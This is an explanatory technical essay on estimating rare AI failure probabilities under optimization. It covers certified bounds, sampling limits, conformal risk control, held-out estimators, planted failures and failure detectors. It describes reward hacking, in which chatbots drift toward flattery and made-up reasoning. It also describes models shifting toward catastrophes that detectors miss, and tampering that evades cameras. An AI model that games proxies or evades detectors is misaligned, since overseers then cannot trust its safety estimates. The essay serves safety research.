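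The problem remains even without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, and both 2026 papers cite experiments in which its true quality again rises and then falls as it moves further from the original. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that the same thing happens when developers leave the chatbot unchanged and only use a reward model to select among its answers. According to the paper, a reward model can't represent everything people care about, so strong optimization pushes a chatbot towards changes that the reward model can't detect or wrongly scores as improvements. Answers may become longer, agree more with the user, or include made-up reasoning.

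How far training can safely go presumably depends on how good the proxy is. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data used to train their proxies but, as the 2026 paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out, they didn't find an explicit law for its effect. The paper also criticizes later work for taking the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence from the original model the reward model's training data can support.

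A developer can't use these curves to predict when an estimated failure probability will stop being useful. A reward model makes mistakes where it was trained on too few comparisons, while a calculated estimate is wrong where the calculation leaves out a correlation that matters, so there is no reason to expect the peak in the same place. The peak would also be harder to find. A chatbot developer can ask people to judge a few hundred new answers at each stage of training and stop when the ratings begin to fall, but this doesn't work for a failure too rare to sample.

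## Ways to keep a check on the estimate during training

A check on the estimate p̂ helps only if training doesn't also make the check unreliable. Developers can replace the best guess with a proven bound, run the model on fresh inputs, keep a second estimator out of training, insert failures at a known rate, or add a safety margin and stop training when other evidence starts to contradict the estimate.

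### Certified bounds

A certified bound U is at least as large as p for every setting of the weights. If developers train until U is one in a million, then p is at most one in a million, whatever the training did to the model. In the earlier notation, ln p̂ = ln p + e, using U as p̂ keeps the error e at or above zero, so training that shrinks e just makes the bound tighter.

The bound may be too loose to be useful. The simplest way to compute one is interval propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible values of each unit through the network. To add two units, it adds their lowest values and adds their highest values. To subtract one unit from another, it takes the first's lowest value minus the second's highest as the new lowest value, and the first's highest minus the second's lowest as the new highest. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval propagation puts x − x between −2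 and 2, although the answer is always 0, because it doesn't account for both terms being the same x.

This looseness compounds with depth. Suppose x and y are each between −1 and 1, and a layer turns them into (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Applying the layer twice gives back x and y, but each application widens the intervals by a factor of √2. After twenty layers, the bounds are −1,024 and 1,024, even though the network's outputs are still between −1 and 1.

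Certified training makes the bound part of the training loss, so that gradient descent finds weights that keep the intervals narrow. Researchers mostly use it on image classifiers, to prove that no small change to an image will change the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's answer is correct and has such a proof.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give recent figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They allow each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Their seven-layer network classifies 53.7% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.8%. A network of the same design that they trained only against attacks classifies 73.6% of unaltered images correctly, but the verifier, a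 slower program that searches for a proof, couldn't prove anything about the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit.

The certified network is less accurate, but its robustness is known much more precisely. The strongest attacks failed on 36.7% of its images, so the true share that withstands every allowed change is between 35.8% and 36.7%. For the other network, the attacks failed on 42.0% of images, and the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 42.0%. Certification is easier when the changes are small and the task is simple. Melis and colleagues certify 98.5% of images of handwritten digits for the smaller of two sizes of change, but the 1.5% left without a proof is still far more than one in a billion.

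Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that most papers report a single trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, which can make a method look better or worse than it is. When they tuned each method across the whole range of trade-offs, they often beat the published results. They also found that recent progress was smaller than the papers had claimed, especially for larger changes to the image.

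Tighter bounds often train worse networks than looser ones. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bound. Interval propagation, the loosest, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while the tighter methods gave between 69.8% and 83.7%. They prove that if one bound is strictly tighter than another, a perfect optimizer would do at least as well with it. But gradient descent isn't a perfect optimizer, and the tighter bounds either jump suddenly as the weights change or respond very unevenly to small changes. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss to get around this. Similarly, Gabriel Wu found in his experiments that an estimate with a badly wrong value could still be a good training target.

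The leading methods no longer train on true bounds. Melis and colleagues minimize a weighted mixture of the loss under attack, which tends to be too low, and the loss from interval propagation, which is too high. The mixture itself isn't a bound. As they lowered the weight on the interval loss, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply. Only the verifier, which they run on the finished network, provides a guarantee. For failure probabilities, it also seems sensible to train on whatever works and then check the result with a verifier whose estimate can't be too low, if anyone can build one.

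*Probabilistic verification* tries to bound p itself, which a proof about small changes to particular images does not do. It usually works by splitting up the input space. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the network fails when x is above 0.9. The program cuts the range into eighths and bounds the network's output on each piece. It can prove that the first seven pieces are safe but can't decide about the last, so p is between 0 and 0.125. It then halves the undecided piece and proves that the network always fails on the upper half, so p is between 0.0625 and 0.125. One more split narrows this to between about 0.094 and 0.125.

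*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) refines bounds in this way and cuts the time for various standard test problems from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to find the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, so that it can split the space there. Splitting the space is much harder for language models. To prove that p is below 10⁻⁹, the program has to prove that pieces containing all but a billionth of the probability are safe, and halving each side of a thousand-dimensional space just once makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

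### Fresh samples

Sampling gives a much cheaper bound, although it holds only with a stated confidence. If a model has run on n independent inputs without failing, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Three million clean runs therefore give a limit of one in a million. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The rule doesn't depend on how the model works, so it catches any estimator error that leaves p above the limit. In the invented example where every clause shared a variable, the independence estimate after ten clauses was 0.26 and the true probability was 0.53. A hundred runs would have produced about 53 failures instead of 26, immediately showing the developer that the estimate was wrong.

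A clean record can't confirm an estimate far below the limit, though.

The limit also stops being valid if developers use the same samples to choose the model. Suppose they test a thousand models on the same thousand inputs, and each model fails on average one time in 200, independently of the others. Each model has a 0.7% chance of passing on every input, so six or seven of them probably will. A developer who picks one of these and applies the rule will report a limit of 0.3%, when the true rate is 0.5%.

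If the K candidates were fixed before the test, the limit can be corrected for this by replacing the 3 in the rule with ln(20K). For a thousand models, that is 9.9, and the limit rises to about 1%. The correction grows slowly enough that the limit is still useful when choosing among a million models. Gradient descent is different because it can move to any setting of the weights in response to the samples. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and the same correction then gives a limit of about 11 billion divided by n. In practice, developers who have trained on a batch of inputs need a new batch to test on, and another if the test results lead them to train further.

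*SAVER* (2024), a software toolbox for checking networks by sampling, uses a stronger statistical result that limits the error across a whole distribution at once. A tester can measure how far each output is from the edge of the safe region, then decide after seeing the data how much to enlarge that region to reach the desired probability of safety. This takes about 1.8 million runs to be accurate to within one in a thousand at every possible threshold, with 95% confidence. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the 3/n rule needs 3,000 runs without a failure to limit the failure probability to one in a thousand.

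*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, is a more economical way to choose a threshold from data. Suppose a chatbot refuses any request whose risk score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more and never makes it fail more. The developers take n requests, which they haven't used in training, and count the failures k at each threshold. They then pick the highest threshold for which

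(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the failure rate they are willing to accept, and the condition also holds at every lower threshold. With 9,999 requests and an α of one in a thousand, they can allow nine failures. The method guarantees that the chance of failure on the next request is at most α, even though they chose the threshold by looking at the same data.

The guarantee depends on the next request coming from the same source as the first n, and on failures never increasing as the threshold falls. It is an average over all the batches of requests the developers might have drawn, so an unlucky batch can give a threshold that is too high. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the guarantee applies at the scale of the calibration data, whereas tail extrapolation is meant to reach beyond that scale by assuming something about the tail's shape. Even with no failures, α can't be below 1/(n + 1), so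 a guarantee of one in a billion takes about a billion requests.

### A second estimator kept out of training

When failures are too rare to sample, developers could train against one estimator and monitor another, which helps if the two rely on different assumptions. In the invented example, an estimator that handles one variable at a time would have exposed the shared variable, but it would not have exposed a shared condition on two variables.

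A second estimator gives less protection the more closely its errors follow those of the first. Suppose that, measured in powers of ten, the two errors vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also, optimistically, that this relationship survives training. If training pushes the first estimate six powers of ten too low, the second will on average be three powers too low. The gap between them is a clear warning, though the second estimate is still wrong by a factor of a thousand. With a correlation of 0.9, the second estimate will on average be 5.4 powers too low, and the two will differ by only a factor of four, which most developers would take for agreement.

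Some pairs of existing methods err in different ways. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, Quadratic Logit Decomposition mostly overestimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens, while importance sampling often returned zero for them. But both methods use the same detector and the same input distribution, so their agreement is not evidence that either the detector or the distribution is right. Both could also miss a failure that no search finds and that leaves no trace in the model's activations on ordinary inputs.

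Developers can also optimize against a held-out estimator without computing its gradient. They do this if they save a hundred versions of the model during training and release the one with the lowest second estimate. With the spreads used earlier for the optimizer's curse, the model chosen this way from a hundred independent ones would have a second estimate about 60 times too low. Successive versions from one training run resemble each other, so the effect should be smaller, but not zero. Restarting training each time the second estimator raises an alarm, until it no longer does, has a similar effect. Developers could reserve a third estimator for the final decision and look at it only once, but few good estimators with unrelated errors currently exist.

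Repeated use doesn't make the check in certified training less reliable, because a proof about a given image stays valid however many networks developers tried before finding one that passed. A best-guess estimator can become less reliable with repeated use, so developers would have to limit how often they use it.

### Planted failures and failures common enough to count

Another option is to give the model a failure whose rate is known. Suppose developers train a copy of the model to output a harmless marker phrase on the five-word pattern from the importance sampling example, which D produces with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody will see it in an ordinary test. But the developers know the trigger, so they can insert it on purpose and count how often the phrase appears:

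p = 10⁻¹⁰ × (share of triggered inputs that produce the phrase).

(This leaves out any other inputs that produce the phrase.) A few hundred runs can measure the second factor, and the developers can repeat the measurement throughout training. Suppose they train against p̂ until it has fallen a thousandfold, and the model still produces the phrase on 40% of triggered inputs. If it produced the phrase on all of them at the start, the true rate has fallen by a factor of only 2.5. This is the only remedy here that gives ground truth for a very rare failure during training.

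A serious weakness of this method is that planted failures may not resemble the ones that training leaves behind. Suppose an estimator detects 95 out of 100 planted failures. If training removes every failure the estimator detects, it will detect none of those that remain, so the 95% rate describes only the failures before training. A planted failure is also likely to have a simple trigger and a compact mechanism, because somebody had to design it and insert it quickly. Training might also change the trigger without removing the behaviour. The developers would then insert the old trigger words, see no failure and wrongly conclude that it had gone.

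Schwarzer and Niekum used something like planted failures in their two experiments, since they chose how often the dangerous prompts and the trap-filled layouts appeared. They defend the design by citing studies in which harmful prompts fall into distinct clusters, but they call their mixtures synthetic and leave naturally arising rare failures as an open problem. A harder and probably more informative test would have a red team train the planted failure to keep working while p̂ falls, which would at least put it under the same pressure as the failures that matter.

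Developers can also test the procedure on a failure common enough to measure by sampling. For example, they could train against p̂ for a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, then sample to check whether p falls too. Gabriel Wu ran experiments of this kind, and in five of his 16 networks, training on the estimate reduced the true accuracy. A method that fails this test is a poor candidate for rarer failures. Passing is weaker evidence, because the estimator's errors may grow as failures get rarer, as they did in Parulekar and Liu's tests.

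Pernice and Aranguri describe a way to connect the two ranges in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They take a language model, Qwen 3 4B, and a version of it from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. At each step they mix the two models' scores for the next token,

mixed score = α × (original model) + (1 − α) × (altered model),

and generate text from the mixture. When α is low, the mixture often complies with harmful requests, so they can count how often. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, once the rate is below one half. If a mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.7 and 1% of the time at α = 0.8, the line gives one in ten thousand at α = 1, which is the original model.

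They tested this on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to tell which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and better than importance sampling. But their score depends only on how a method ranks the requests. Estimates that were all a hundred times too low would have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show that the estimates are calibrated.

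Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an observation and may not hold elsewhere. The method also needs a second model in which the failure is common. Such a model is easy to produce when only refusals prevent the failure, but much harder when the failure depends on a rare trigger, because removing refusals may not make the trigger more common. The method seems most useful as a held-out check on one kind of failure. If developers trained against the extrapolated figure, they would reward any bend in the curve between the last measured mixture and the original model.

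### Margins and stopping rules

The most obvious way to add a safety margin is to multiply p̂ by a fixed factor. This changes what developers report but doesn't affect training, because the factor only adds a constant to ln p̂ and leaves its gradient unchanged. A fixed factor may also be too small, because the optimizer's curse gets worse with more candidates. The margin has to grow with the amount of optimization, and nobody knows how fast it has to grow for gradient descent.

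A margin that depends on the weights can change what training does. Return to the formula with the shared variable, and suppose the developers allow a 1% chance that the clauses have a common cause that makes the model fail half the time. Their estimate after k clauses is

p̂ = 0.99 × (7/8)^k + 0.01 × 0.5.

After 100 clauses, this estimate is 0.5%, compared with 1.6 in a million for the plain independence estimate. It is still a hundred times too low, but another hundred clauses would lower it by only about one part in 3,000. Adding clauses therefore gains almost nothing in training, and the developers can see that they won't get the estimate below 0.5% without ruling out a common cause.

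The 1% margin might be fair for formulas that nobody has optimized, but training favours the formulas for which it is too low. Developers could instead compute several estimates and use the spread between them as the margin, which steers training away from models on which the estimators disagree. But training can then lower the margin by making the estimators agree, and they may agree on the wrong number.

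A related idea is to train the model to be easier to evaluate. Schwarzer and Niekum credit it to Deshmukh and colleagues, who penalized a decision-making system for behaviour that an evaluator estimated badly. This steered the system towards situations where the evaluator was accurate. Computing the penalty requires knowing the true values, as does Schwarzer and Niekum's own method of training for predictable failures.

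Developers can also decide in advance to stop training when p̂ and a check diverge. If p̂ is one in a million and one failure appears in ten thousand runs, something is probably wrong, since the chance of that would be about 1% if p̂ were correct. For rarer failures, the check has to be a second estimator, and developers can watch the ratio between the two estimates. Parulekar and Liu found that repeated runs of the same activation method differ very little, so if the ratio jumps sharply from one version of a model to the next, noise in a method of that kind is unlikely to be the cause.

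Frequent checking causes false alarms. A developer who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of a hundred versions should expect about five alarms even if nothing is wrong. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real problems. Developers can learn from an alarm by discarding the run and changing the estimator, but if they adjust a few settings and try again until the alarm stays off, they have started to train against the check.

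### The failure detector

All of these remedies concern whether p̂ matches p, and p counts only the failures that the detector C flags. Xu argued in 2024 that a detector with even a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would probably be good enough. The idea is easier to assess with symbols. Let h be the rate of catastrophic outputs, c the chance that C flags one, and f the rate of false alarms. Then, for small h,

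p ≈ h × c + f.

If c is at least 10⁻⁶, h can't be more than a million times p. To bring the rate of catastrophes below 10⁻¹², developers need to get p below 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling can't realistically measure a probability that small, but a calculated estimate can be arbitrarily small, so a weak detector is much less of a handicap than it might seem.

The argument works only if c stays above one in a million for every catastrophe the model might produce, including after training. If C always gives the same verdict on the same output, c is either 0 or 1 for any one output, so "one in a million" must be an average over the different forms a catastrophe could take. Training can shift the model towards the forms that C misses, where c is 0.

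Randomness that the model can't predict would help. Suppose C picks one output in a million at random and examines it with every available tool. The model can't lower an output's chance of being picked, so c stays at one in a million for any catastrophe that the full examination would catch. For a catastrophe that no examination would catch, c is zero, and the argument fails.

False alarms set a second limit. If h is 10⁻¹² and c is 10⁻⁶, the catastrophes contribute 10⁻¹⁸ to p, and a false alarm rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would contribute a thousand times as much.

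The Alignment Research Center applies the same reasoning to an older thought experiment, in which an AI system guards a diamond and somebody might tamper with the cameras. Even a skilled thief might slip up and get caught one time in a trillion. The Center hopes that training the system to make *detectable* tampering less likely will make all tampering less likely. This works if training removes the causes that detectable and undetectable tampering share, but fails if it only makes the tampering more skilful.

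To make detectors more robust, the Center hopes to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions the model chose because they would look harmless, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. It hasn't made better detectors a priority because it thinks the search for a good way to estimate the probability is more likely to fail than the search for a worthwhile definition of catastrophe. That ordering is reasonable for a research programme, but a developer about to train against p̂ needs both a good estimation method and a worthwhile definition.

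The input distribution D is just as hard to check using the calculation alone. The Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs to broaden the distribution. In the extreme case, D gives every possible text the same probability, so it must include any input that causes a catastrophe. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular text of a thousand tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰, and most failures in such a distribution would be on gibberish. The Center also suggests having AI systems modify real inputs, which gives more plausible texts but covers only what those systems can produce.

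| Remedy | Errors in the estimator | Errors in the detector | Errors in the input distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified bound | Rules out underestimates, but is usually too loose for rare failures | Misses them | Misses them; the proof covers only the stated inputs |
| Fresh samples | Catches them if p is above about 3/n | Catches common ones if people judge the outputs | Catches common ones if the inputs come from real use |
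| Conformal risk control | Replaces the estimate with a guarantee, but only down to about 1/n | Misses them unless people judge the outputs | Assumes there are none |
| Second estimator | Catches errors that the two estimators don't share | Misses them if both use the same detector | Misses them if both use the same distribution |
| Planted failures | Catches them on failures like the planted ones | Can measure how often the detector catches planted harm | Misses triggers that nobody thought of |
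| Rehearsal on common failures | Shows whether training separates p̂ from p, at rates high enough to count | Catches them if people also judge the outputs | Misses them |
| Margin for uncertainty | Covers errors that the developers allowed for | Covers them only if the margin includes missed harm | Covers them only if the margin includes doubt about D |
| Stopping rule | Limits the damage from errors that the chosen check can detect | Depends on the check | Depends on the check |
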